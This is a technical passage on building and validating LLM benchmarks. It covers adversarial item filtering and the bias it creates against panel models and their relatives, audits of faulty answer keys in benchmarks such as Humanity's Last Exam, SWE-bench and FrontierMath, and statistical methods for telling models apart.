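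A vote threshold guarantees that the kept questions are hard for the panel, but it doesn't set how many are kept. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran eight small open models on MMLU and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four of the models answered correctly. BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of programming tasks, similarly requires that fewer than half of a panel solve each task, among other criteria (Li, *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, 2026). These criteria leave only 148 of the original 1,140 tasks.

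The small models used to filter MMLU-Pro's questions were much weaker than the models the test was meant to separate. A question that most of the small models solve is unlikely to help rank frontier models, so removing it loses little. GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 1 point on MMLU and by 9 points on MMLU-Pro. The wider gap can't be attributed to the filter alone, because MMLU-Pro also has more answer options and many new questions.

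Some test builders filter questions while people are still writing them. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, dropped candidates that too many models answered correctly. For *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), professional linguists in 30 languages wrote sentences with or without a grammatical error. A web app immediately showed them which of five models misjudged each sentence, and they were paid only for sentences that misled at least two. Other linguists then checked the sentences and approved about 83% of them. This left 110 to 140 sentences per language. The researchers chose 100 of these, half with errors and half without, mainly by how many of the five models each had misled.

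The opponent can also be a single model that improves as the writing goes on. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes how this worked for Adversarial NLI, a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote examples to fool the language model BERT-Large in the first round and the stronger RoBERTa-Large in the next two. Before each round, the researchers trained the opponent on the data collected so far, so writers had to find errors that this training hadn't fixed. Dynabench turned the approach into a platform where people can keep writing examples to fool models.

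### Removing surface clues with AFLite

AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, removes questions whose answers a simple classifier can guess from surface patterns. Suppose in a set of yes-or-no questions about contracts, most questions containing "ever" have the answer "no". A model trained on part of that set could do well on the rest without understanding any contract.

*WinoGrande* (2019) introduced the method, and Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, tested it on several other datasets. It works as follows:

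1. Train a language model on a small share of the questions, then set that share aside.
2. Use this model to turn each remaining question into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text.
3. Split the questions at random into two parts. Train a linear classifier, which only weighs and adds up the numbers, on one part and let it predict the answers in the other.
4. Repeat step 3 with many random splits. A question's predictability score is the share of correct predictions among the splits in which the classifier hadn't trained on it.
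5. Remove the questions with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, provided that they reach a threshold.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the set has shrunk to the target size or too few questions reach the threshold.

For example, if classifiers predict the answer to a question 40 times and are right 34 times, the question's score is 0.85. If the threshold is 0.75, the question is a candidate for removal. WinoGrande's questions ask what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (2020) reports that WinoGrande used a 75% threshold and kept 12,282 of about 44,000 questions.

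On SNLI, a large inference dataset, filtering cut model accuracy from 92% to 62%, while people still did well. Evidence also suggests that AFLite removes shortcuts, not just easy questions. Le Bras and colleagues tested models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat word-matching shortcuts. On one type of pair, a model trained on the full SNLI data scored 28%, one trained on the filtered third scored 46%, and one trained on a random third scored 20%.

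AFLite filters each question separately, which can break up matched pairs. WinoGrande's questions came in pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports that the filter often removed only one question from a pair, leaving slightly more than half of the kept questions without a partner. A later system scored 91.2% on the benchmark, but according to the paper, that score reflects little progress in common sense.

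Any filter that keeps only the questions models fail will remove the matched controls for trap questions, because models are supposed to pass those controls. A builder should therefore keep or drop each trap and its control together, based on whether models fail the trap.

Surface clues matter less when models answer one question at a time and haven't trained on the set. In M-GATE's Kinyarwanda sentences, a rule based on length is right 90% of the time, because sentences with errors tend to be shorter. Burkert and colleagues checked the four languages where these clues were strongest and found no sign that models benefited from them. AFLite is still worth considering when developers can train on similar questions.

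### Failed by all or failed by some

The strictest filter keeps only items that every panel model fails. All panel models score zero on the answers used for selection, so those scores can't rank them. If the models answer again, they will score somewhat higher, because some of the failures were one-time errors.

Suppose a pool has 100 items of difficulty 0, 100 of difficulty 2 and 100 of difficulty 5. Four panel models, with abilities −1, 0, 1 and 2, answer each item once. Under the Rasch model, all four are expected to fail about 125 items. On about 167 items, some fail and some pass, and all four pass the few that remain. The table shows the expected scores when models answer the kept items in a new run:

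| Model | Items that all four failed | Items that only some failed |
|---|---|---|
| Panel model, ability 1 | 8.7% | 50.8% |
| Panel model, ability 2 | 16.7% | 68.6% |
| *Gap in points* | *8* | *18* |
| Later model, ability 5 | 61.6% | 95.5% |
| Later model, ability 6 | 79.5% | 97.9% |
| *Gap in points* | *18* | *2* |

Items that only some models failed are better for comparing models like those on the panel, while items that all of them failed are better for much stronger future models. Broken items also end up in the second group, so its items are useful only if they are sound.

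Dropping the items that all models pass or all models fail makes the gaps between scores look larger without adding information. On SWE-bench Verified, only 164 of the 500 tasks separate the ten best systems. Suppose two of these systems solve 390 and 380 of the 500 tasks, a gap of 2 points. On the 164 tasks alone, they solve 105 and 95, a gap of 6.1 points. The difference is still ten tasks, so it is no less likely to be due to chance.

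Li reports that Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty submissions using only the tasks that some but not all of the top twenty had solved. The scores spread out and three neighbouring pairs swapped places, but no neighbouring pair became statistically distinguishable. The benefit of dropping the other tasks is that the builder can use the saved runs on new items of useful difficulty.

### What filtering does to scores

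M-GATE shows how far selection can lower scores. Its grammar task uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when a model judges every sentence correctly, 0 at chance level and −1 when every judgment is wrong. The two best of 53 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, scored 0.36, or about 68% correct judgments. The median model scored −0.02.

Burkert and colleagues also ran five model configurations on 541 sentences that had passed the linguists' checks but hadn't made it into the benchmark:

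| Model | Ordinary errors | Selected sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | −0.16 |

Taken alone, the scores on selected sentences could make models seem barely able to recognise a grammatical error. The scores on ordinary errors are higher, but they probably overstate the models' ability, because the sentences the researchers call unselected include only those that had misled at most one panel model. On a random sample of everything the linguists wrote, models would probably score somewhere in between.

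The selected sentences separated the models better. GPT-5.5 was 0.04 behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on ordinary errors and 0.18 behind on selected sentences. Burkert and colleagues advise against reading differences below 0.05 as a ranking, so only the gap on selected sentences is large enough to rank the two models.

Selection can also push scores below chance. The lowest score, −0.34, belongs to Qwen 3-235B, which judged only about a third of the sentences correctly. Qwen wasn't on the panel, but it apparently shared the panel's misjudgments, and the linguists had looked for sentences that the panel misjudged. The median score fell clearly as the number of panel models that had misjudged a sentence rose, from 0.19 for two models to 0.00 for three and −0.35 for four or five. The exact values aren't comparable because the mix of errors and correct sentences differs between these groups.

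Phang and colleagues found similar effects in an older, more systematic experiment. They used each of 18 language models in turn as the adversary, the model that supplies AFLite's embeddings, to filter four datasets. They did not train the classifiers on the test questions. They then scored all 18 models on every filtered set.

Filtering with stronger adversaries left harder questions. On MNLI, an inference dataset with three possible answers, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The models' ranking also changed from one adversary to the next.

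Noise may explain much of that reshuffling. When all models score between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move a model several places. On the two commonsense datasets, where scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the order varied there too.

But noise can't explain why a model nearly always dropped several places in the ranking, and never rose, when the filter used the same base model. Similarly, in Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the two rounds of questions that people had written to fool it, while most other models scored at chance.

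Filtering with stronger adversaries also kept more questions that human labellers had disagreed on. Their disagreement may be a sign of faulty questions as well as difficult ones.

### The penalty for having a vote

Li proves that a panel member's own vote can never raise its score on the filtered set if the same answers are used for voting and scoring.

Suppose a panel consists of models A, B, C and D, and the builder keeps an item if fewer than half of them (none or one) pass it. The builder keeps any item that B, C and D all fail and drops any item that two or three of them pass, regardless of A's result. A's result matters only when exactly one of the others passes, and the builder then keeps the item only if A fails it. A has therefore failed every item whose inclusion depended on its result.

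Now compare A with an equally good model, U, that isn't on the panel. Both solve 46 of 100 items in the pool:

| How many of B, C and D pass | Items | A passes | U passes | Items kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 10 | 10 | all 40 |
| One | 30 | 12 | 12 | the 18 that A failed |
| Two or three | 30 | 24 | 24 | none |

Suppose U solves 6 of the 18 middle-row items that A failed. Of the 58 items in the filtered set, A then solves 10 (17.2%) and U solves 16 (27.6%). If U had been on the panel instead of A, the filter would have kept the 18 middle-row items that U failed. A solves 6 of those, so the two scores would be reversed. Being on the panel lowers A's score by 10.3 percentage points, although the two models are equally good.

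The general formula is:

penalty = (e × s + l × (1 − s)) / n

Here n is the number of items kept when A votes, and s is A's score on the set kept when U votes instead. The count e covers items kept only when A votes, all of which A fails, and l covers items kept only when U votes, all of which A passes. In the example, n is 58, e and l are both 6, and s is 16/58, which again gives 10.3 points. Neither term can be negative, whatever the panel, threshold or pool.

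The formula determines the direction of the effect, but its size depends on the data. Li measured it on stored results by drawing random panels and applying the published benchmarks' rules. Li compared replacing the scored model with replacing another member, to control for the effect of changing the panel at all. On BigCodeBench, having a vote lowered a member's score by 4.07 points on a panel of 8 and by 0.39 points on a panel of 96. On MMLU, under MMLU-Pro's rule, it lowered the score by 6.48 points with 8 members and by 1.03 with 64.

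On BigCodeBench, doubling the panel roughly halves the penalty, because the penalty times the number of members stays between about 32 and 38 points. Enlarging the panel helps less on MMLU, where this product rises from 39 points with 4 members to 66 with 32 or 64. A penalty of 4 to 6 points is larger than many of the gaps between models on leaderboards. In MMLU-Pro's first results, for example, Gemini 1.5 Pro led Claude 3 Opus by 0.5 points.

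### How far the effect spreads

The proof no longer applies when a model answers again or gets a different prompt, because the new answers weren't used to select the questions. The penalty may remain if the model tends to fail the same questions.

BigCodeBench can be used to measure how much of this bias comes from lasting weaknesses, because it presents each task in two formats, a detailed code description and a shorter instruction in plain language. Li let panels of eight models vote with their answers to the first format, then scored them on the second. Panel members lost 1.24 points on the second format, compared with 4.05 on the answers used for voting. Across panel sizes, and with the formats switched, the penalty was about a third as large in the format not used for voting. The rest of the penalty apparently comes from errors tied to one format or one run. Scoring models on new answers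 therefore removes part of the bias but leaves the part that comes from lasting weaknesses.

The effect also extends to related models that did not vote. Li compared panels of eight that had four members from one model line, such as Qwen, with panels that had only one member from that line. The line's other models scored 0.66 points lower on the tasks chosen by the panels with four, relative to similar models from other lines. The effect appeared in six of the seven lines but was always less than a point.

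M-GATE shows a larger family effect. For each developer on the panel, Burkert and colleagues rescored all models on only the sentences that would have qualified without that developer's model, because they had misled at least two of the other four panel models. The scores of Meta's models rose by 0.11 more than those of other developers' models, and the scores of DeepSeek's and xAI's models by 0.07 more. For Google and OpenAI, the differences were only 0.02 and −0.01. The xAI models on the leaderboard had never been on the panel, so their disadvantage must have come from xAI's panel model, Grok 4.1 Fast.

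### Did the filter change MMLU-Pro's ranking?

Four of the eight models used to filter MMLU-Pro's questions belonged to the Llama 2 line, so related models could be expected to do badly on the questions that were kept. Li identified 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 original questions in the released MMLU-Pro and looked up how models had scored on them in the original four-option format. The filter models' results on each question aren't public, and experts removed more questions after the filtering, so Li's results reflect both steps.

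Five of the filter models had stored results. On average, they scored 1.68 points lower on the kept questions than expected from their overall scores, based on similar models that weren't used in the filter. Llama-2-13B lost 5.36 points and Llama-2-7B lost 2.02, but Yi-6B gained about a point. A gain doesn't contradict the proof, because these answers came from later runs rather than from the vote. On MMLU-Pro's own questions, which have up to ten options, the average loss was similar at 1.57 points. This is weak evidence, though, because about one in seven groups of comparison models of the same size lost at least as much.

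Li then compared how 75 models (the five filter models and 70 unrelated ones) ranked on the kept questions and on all questions. Of the 2,775 pairs of models, 261 changed order, while random sets of questions from the same subjects would change only 16 to 39. Most of the 261 changes were between models that scored close to guessing on the kept questions. Unrelated models that scored below 40% overall scored 24% to 27% on the kept questions, where guessing gives 25%. Among the 35 models that scored at least 30% on the kept questions, only 7 of 595 pairs changed order, which is within the range for random sets.

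None of the 261 changes was statistically established. When Li added 79 models derived from the filter models, 36 reversals were statistically established. In all 36, the model that fell behind descended from Llama-2-7B or Llama-2-13B.

Filtering hardly changed the order of models that scored well above guessing and weren't related to the panel. On BigCodeBench-Hard, there was likewise no established reversal among 11,628 pairs of models. However, the benchmark has only 148 tasks, and even random sets of that size change the order of 615 to 975 pairs, so a modest bias would be hard to see.

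### Reducing the bias

A larger panel reduces the penalty from a member's own vote, but it costs more to run and doesn't remove the penalty from other members of the same line. In Li's random panels, this second penalty didn't shrink as the panel grew, because larger panels also contained more models from each line. On MMLU, it stayed between 0.25 and 1.26 points.

A more varied panel limits the influence of any one line. Replacing three of a line's four models on the panel with models from other lines removed the 0.66-point disadvantage that Li measured between the two panels. Li didn't test whether the resulting ranking was more accurate. Variety also can't protect against mistakes that most models share. M-GATE's panel had models from five developers, and a model from a sixth developer still scored lowest.

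The most direct remedy is to select items with some models and score others. M-GATE kept flagship models off its selection panel for this reason, although two flagship models helped break ties. The drawback is that the models used for selection can't be fairly compared with the rest. A panel of weaker models also can't show whether the kept items are at the right level for stronger ones. And the models being scored may still be related to those on the panel. Another study that Li describes divides models by owner, selecting items with the models of half the owners and scoring the models of the other half. But one company can release a model built on another company's, so related models may still end up in different halves.

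If a panel member has to appear on the leaderboard, the builder can list it separately and mark its relatives. Li recommends that benchmarks publish the panel's members and their model lines, the voting rule, how the rule treats ties and each member's result on each item. Anyone comparing models should also state whether the scored answers are the same ones used in the vote. These steps warn readers about the bias but don't correct the scores.

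A builder who has the individual votes can also repeat M-GATE's family check without rerunning any models. For each family, the builder keeps only the items that would have qualified without that family's vote, then checks whether the family's scores rise more than those of other models. This check can't recover items that the original filter rejected.

It also helps to know what the filtered ranking means for the original pool. When a filter removes whole items, one model's lead over another on the pool is a weighted average:

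lead on pool = share kept × lead on kept items + share removed × lead on removed items

Suppose a builder keeps 200 of 1,000 items, and model A leads model B by 10 points on them. Those items contribute 0.2 × 10, or 2 points, to A's lead on the full set. B would still be ahead overall if it led by more than 2.5 points on the 800 removed items. The builder can check this by running both models on the removed items, or on a random sample of them.

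## Checking that hard questions have sound answers

Filtering for difficulty removes sound questions much faster than broken ones. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 questions in a pool (3%) have wrong answer keys, and the builder keeps only the questions that a model fails. When the model answers one of those 30 correctly, it is marked wrong, so the question stays in the pool.

| Model solves this share of sound questions | Sound questions kept | Broken questions kept | Broken share of the kept set |
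|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 485 | 30 | 6% |
| 90% | 97 | 30 | 24% |
| 99% | about 10 | 30 | 76% |

A stronger filtering model leaves more questions to check for each sound one. To end up with 100 sound questions, a builder has to check about 131 kept questions after filtering with the 90% model, but about 410 after filtering a pool of more than 10,000 with the 99% model. These counts are slightly pessimistic, because models sometimes make the same mistake as the answer key. But *MMGist* found a defect rate of the same order, 27.8%, among questions all 12 models failed, and AFLite's strongest adversaries also left more questions with disputed labels.

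### What audits have found

Humanity's Last Exam, itself a filtered set, is the most closely audited example. Its reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025). In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse used human reviewers and AI to check the biology and chemistry questions against published literature. FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading and released a smaller set of vetted questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

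Phan and colleagues, who made the exam, responded with their own review. They estimated expert disagreement at 18% for this part of the exam, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer counted as disagreement. Their estimate for the whole exam was 15.4%. They also offered a bounty for reported errors and started HLE-Rolling, a version they keep updating.

Whether the figure is 18% or 25% depends on the voting rule. Suppose three reviewers each object to 70% of flawed questions and 5% of sound ones, independently of one another. If one objection is enough to flag a question, they flag 97% of the flawed questions but also 14% of the sound ones. If two are needed, they flag 78% of the flawed questions and under 1% of the sound ones. A single objection is therefore a better reason to recheck a question than to drop it.

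In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, re-examined all 2,500 questions. Experts, helped by models, accepted 668 as released. For faulty questions that seemed fixable, two outside teams proposed repairs and in-house experts chose the final version, which added 1,143 repaired questions to the accepted set. The remaining 689 are still uncertain. Some repairs changed only the written explanation, which plays no part in scoring, so the 73% of questions not accepted as released can't all be counted as wrong.

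After the repairs, seven models scored 8 to 12 points higher on the text questions overall and 30 to 40 points higher on those with a repaired statement or key. The two gains imply that about a quarter of the text questions had a fault that could affect the score.

Coding tasks can have faulty tests instead of faulty answer keys. OpenAI had three experts review each task in SWE-bench Verified before releasing it in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, that is 16% of the benchmark.

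In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function called get_annotation, a name the task description never mentions, so correct code that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One task describes a single bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.

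OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, partly because models had also seen some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description. Passing a broken item can therefore suggest that a model has seen the solution.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then ran tests and inspected the code for each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). A separate review with five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%), and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

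The engineers were more likely than the agents to find tests that let incomplete work pass. They named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. These faults raise scores, so a builder who reviews only failed solutions will miss them. Submitting deliberately incomplete solutions is one way to find them.

FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems written and vetted by mathematicians, had even more errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A corrected version came out in June, after human review. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of the original 350. Seven of the removed problems came from the 50 in the hardest tier.

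Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on the corrected problems, with Claude Fable 5 reaching 87% on the first three tiers and 88% on the hardest. Errors in the test had accounted for some of the apparent room for improvement.

Easy benchmarks have the same problem near the top of the scale. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) built "platinum benchmarks", cleaned so thoroughly that a score of 100% is possible. They gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several frontier models and read every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed badly written questions.

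| Benchmark | Questions examined | Removed | Keys corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU high school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 |
| TabFact (statements about tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 250 | 41 | 6 |
| HotpotQA (reading comprehension) | 250 | 86 | 4 |

The answer key for one SVAMP question lists 2 as the number of bags of cookies, although the question includes the words "You had 14 bags". On most of the fifteen benchmarks, such faults accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures.

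The remaining failures were real model errors. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink". Most of the models, including o3-mini, misread "it" as the pen. When a question asked which of two events happened second, several models named the first event over 85% of the time. If the builder had dismissed the last few percent as noise, these weaknesses would have been missed.

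Repairing a test seems to change models' scores more than their rankings. The seven models in HLE-Verified kept their order, apart from a tie that the repairs broke, and Epoch AI found similar rankings on the corrected FrontierMath. But the gaps between models can change. GPT-5.2 trailed Gemini 3 Pro by 7.1 points on the original Humanity's Last Exam and by 4.9 after the repairs.

### A checking procedure

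Experts are expensive, so the order in which they see questions matters. A builder can proceed as follows:

1. Compute the answer with a program where the task allows it, and confirm that a solution exists, which would have caught the unsolvable river crossings.
2. Have several strong models from different developers answer each remaining question several times without seeing the key.
3. Put the questions on which these models agree on an answer other than the key at the front of the queue.
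4. Next, queue the questions that weak models pass and strong ones fail.
5. Have experts answer the queued questions before they see the key or the models' answers.
6. Keep, repair or remove each question, or set it aside as uncertain, and record the reason.
7. Check a random sample of the questions that nothing has flagged.

Step 3 finds most wrong keys. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong keys, and three strong models each have a 95% chance of answering any question correctly. If their errors are independent, all three will be right on about 26 of the 30, and they will hardly ever agree on a wrong answer to a sound question.

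In practice, models' errors are not independent, and traps are designed to produce the same error in many models. If the pool also contains 20 sound traps that fool all three models, the front of the queue holds about 46 questions, and 20 of them have correct keys.

Agreement among strong models can't establish whether an answer key is right, as two versions of the notice-period question show. Suppose the key gives 30 January as the date 30 days before 1 March 2028, while every strong model answers 31 January. The key is wrong because its writer forgot the leap day. But if the question were about 1 March 2100, with the same key and the same model answers, the key would be right, because 2100 is not a leap year. Checking the date with a calendar program distinguishes the two cases.

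Zhai and colleagues had several models make eight attempts at each question. If the models' answers disagreed extremely with the answer key, the question could go back to experts. The researchers didn't treat high agreement among the models as proof that an answer was correct.

Step 4 can reveal a wrong answer key even when the strong models give different answers. It relies on broken questions tending to separate models poorly, for which BenchBench gave tentative evidence. However, sound trap questions can also separate models poorly.

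A model's stated confidence is another, weaker clue. When Zhai and colleagues repaired faulty question statements, the models' average confidence in their answers rose by 2 to 11 points. Low confidence may therefore point to unclear wording, but hard questions can also cause it. A confident answer that contradicts the key is a stronger sign of an error in the question or key. On the questions with repaired statements or keys, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the mismatch between its confidence and accuracy) fell from 63 to 28.

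Step 5 keeps the experts from approving an answer just because it looks plausible. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI had engineers form their own judgment from the task, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automatic analysis.

Step 7 is necessary because every earlier step starts from some disagreement. If every model reads an ambiguous question the way its writer did, nobody inspects it. Vendrow and colleagues note that their error counts are minimums for this reason.

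### How many questions to check

Reviewers need a larger sample than many builders expect to show that a test set has few errors. The table shows how many randomly chosen questions they must check to support such a claim with 95% confidence.

| Claimed error rate | Sample if reviewers find no errors | Sample if they find one |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Under 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Under 3% | 99 | 157 |
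| Under 1% | 299 | 473 |

When reviewers find no errors, the sample size needed to claim an error rate below a given limit is roughly 3 divided by that limit. Small test sets need somewhat fewer checks because the sample covers much of the set. For a set of 500 questions, 225 checks without an error are enough to claim a rate under 1%.

Estimating a rate that isn't close to zero also takes hundreds of questions. If the true rate is about 5%, reviewers need about 460 questions to estimate it to within 2 percentage points. With 300 questions and a rate of about 15%, the margin is 4 points.

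The sample has to come from the final set. In the example at the start, a random sample of the pool would give an error rate of about 3%, while the questions the 99% model failed have an error rate of 76%. If the final set mixes sources, such as generated puzzles and expert questions, each source needs its own sample.

These figures also hold only if reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 70%, supporting a claim that the error rate is under 3% takes about 140 clean checks instead of 99. According to the website systems-analysis.ru, an earlier second review of 35 FrontierMath problems found two wrong answers and six problems with missing assumptions. Counting all eight gives an error rate of 23%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 40%. If the 35 problems were a random sample and 42% of the problems really had errors, reviewers who noticed every error would find eight or fewer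 less than 2% of the time. The reviewers probably missed some, unless the later audit used a stricter standard.

### When models know more than the reviewers

Expert review fails when the models are better at the subject than the experts. If strong models agree on an answer the reviewers cannot confirm or refute, the builder may be tempted to delete the question or adopt the models' answer. Either choice can favour the models the builder consulted.

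Suppose a pool has 970 sound questions and 30 broken ones. Models A and B each solve 873 of the sound questions, or 90%. The builder deletes the broken questions along with 60 sound ones where A's answer differs from the key. B had solved 45 of those 60. On the remaining 910 questions, A scores 95.9% and B 91.0%, a gap of 4.9 points between two equally good models.

Adopting the models' answers as the new keys would favour A even more. The repairs in HLE-Verified carry some of this risk, because the correcting model's prompt included earlier models' answers. Experts made the final decisions, but the higher scores after the repairs are not independent evidence that the new keys are right. As with filtering, it helps to use some models to correct the keys and compare different ones.

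Reviewers can often check an answer that they couldn't have found themselves. One mathematics question in Humanity's Last Exam required a general formula, and the answer key looked plausible. Working out a few small cases, by hand or with a program, showed that the key was wrong. For other questions, a reviewer can ask each model for its full argument, find the first step where the arguments diverge and check only that step.

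Sometimes the dispute is about what the question means. One question in the exam was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. Models had to say how often the target accepts when both are the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because rounding on real hardware produces small differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to always, which is correct in theory. It would be safer to state in the question whether it is about the theory or the hardware.

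A test set can include problems that no reviewer can solve if a program can verify the answers. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes this approach for unsolved mathematical problems. A program checks each proposed solution, which counts towards the headline result only after a mathematician confirms it. For a set of 68 problems posed by Paul Erdős, Epoch AI uses a checker for proofs written in Lean, so nobody needs to know the answer in advance.

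The main remaining risk is that the formal statement of the problem is wrong, because a valid proof of the wrong statement also passes. Of the 68 statements, 50 came from an existing project and AI wrote the other 18. Epoch AI warns that these may contain errors and is seeking more expert review. Comparing a statement with the original problem is still much easier than solving the problem.

Some questions will remain undecided. Zhai and colleagues labelled each of their 689 uncertain questions with the source of the doubt and the kind of expert who could resolve it. A builder can leave such questions out of the main score and report their results separately. If two models score about the same on the verified questions but very differently on the uncertain ones, experts should review those uncertain questions next.

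## Testing the finished set and renewing it

A set of hard items with sound answers may still fail to separate the models of interest. The panel's scores are a poor test of whether it separates them, because the builder chose the items using those models' answers, and each panel model's own vote lowers its score. The finished set needs to be tested on models that had no part in writing, filtering, checking or calibrating it.

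Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested their shortened safety benchmarks this way. They randomly assigned three quarters of their language models to a calibration group, chose items using only that group, and tested those items on the remaining quarter. They repeated this process 20 times. In *MetaEval*, Wang, Wu and colleagues similarly held back a fifth of 213 models. In their best case, 2.5% of the MMLU-Pro items reproduced the held-out models' full scores with an average error of 1.2%.

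Splitting the models at random is a lenient test, because one Qwen model may land in the calibration group and a close relative in the other. To find out whether a set will work on next year's models, a builder should hold back whole model families and the newest releases from calibration.

The trial also needs a baseline, since randomly chosen items separate many models too. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) presents BenchBuilder, which uses a language model to rate real user prompts for qualities such as complexity and domain knowledge. A set of 250 prompts it selected from WildChat separated 86.7% of model pairs, but 250 random prompts, also from WildChat, separated 75.6%. The selection therefore added only about 11 percentage points.

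### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose two held-out models answer a set of 500 items:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 360 | 30 |
| A fails | 18 | 92 |

Model A scores 78.0% and model B 75.6%, a lead of 2.4 points. Only the 48 items on which they disagree can show which is better. If the models were equally good, each of these items would be as likely to favour one as the other. With b items that only A solves and c that only B solves, the paired test is:

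z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Here z is 12 / √48, or 1.73, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96. By an exact calculation, which is slightly stricter, luck alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 about 11% of the time.

Treating the two scores as unrelated, even though the models mostly pass and fail the same items, gives a standard error of 2.7 points and a z of only 0.9. If the pattern of disagreement stayed the same, the paired test would need about 640 items for an expected z of 1.96, while the unpaired test would need about 2,400. For an 80% chance of crossing that threshold, the paired test would need about 1,300 items.

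Liu and colleagues applied the exact paired test to the top thirty submissions on SWE-bench Verified, and it separated none of the 29 neighbouring pairs. Neighbours' scores differed by a median of one task, but they disagreed on a median of 61 tasks. On the larger Test split, with 2,294 tasks and scores from 0.2% to 52.6%, the same test separated 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs.

Models further apart in the ranking are easier to separate. The significance test separated 194 of the 435 pairs in the top thirty. About 22 pairs would be separated by chance if all thirty systems were equally good. After Liu and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons, only 41 pairs remained. They suggest publishing tiers instead of ranks, with a new tier starting whenever a system is significantly worse than the leader of the current one. This gives tiers of 8, 12 and 10 systems, or two tiers of 19 and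 11 after the correction. Systems in the same tier may still differ, because the test can miss real differences.

Adding more tasks of the same kind would do little to separate the leading systems. Two systems ranked next to each other near the top typically disagree on 54 tasks, where one succeeds and the other fails, but their totals differ by only 2. At that rate, it would take about 26,000 tasks to show a statistically significant difference. If 60% of the disagreements favoured one system, about 900 tasks would be enough. New tasks are therefore most useful when the systems disagree on them and the disagreements mostly favour the same system.

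### Measures of separability

Li, Chiang and colleagues define separability as the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. They calculate the intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the existing results many times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the scores each time. On 20 models from early 2024, their 500-prompt Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of pairs, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench, an older test of open-ended answers.

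Non-overlapping intervals are a much stricter requirement than a significant difference. In the example with 500 items, the methods need these gaps:

| Method | Gap needed, in points |
|---|---|
| 95% intervals don't overlap | 7.4 |
| Difference significant, scores treated as unrelated | 5.2 |
| Difference significant, paired test | 2.7 |

A builder who has item-by-item results should count the pairs that a paired test separates.

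Separability also depends on which models are compared. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (2024) used a different selection of models and reported 80% for Arena-Hard. Adding a few very weak models would raise the percentage without making the test any better at ranking strong ones. The figure is meaningful only with a list of the models, and pairs of models with neighbouring ranks are worth counting separately.

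*ONEBench to Test Them All* (2024) uses the same word for a different measure. It splits a benchmark into random halves, finds the model pairs that both halves rank in the same order and checks whether the combined ranking keeps that order. With two of its three ranking methods, the combined ranking kept the order for 100% of these pairs on every benchmark, so the measure reflects the ranking method more than the items. The share of all pairs that the two halves rank in the same order would be more informative.

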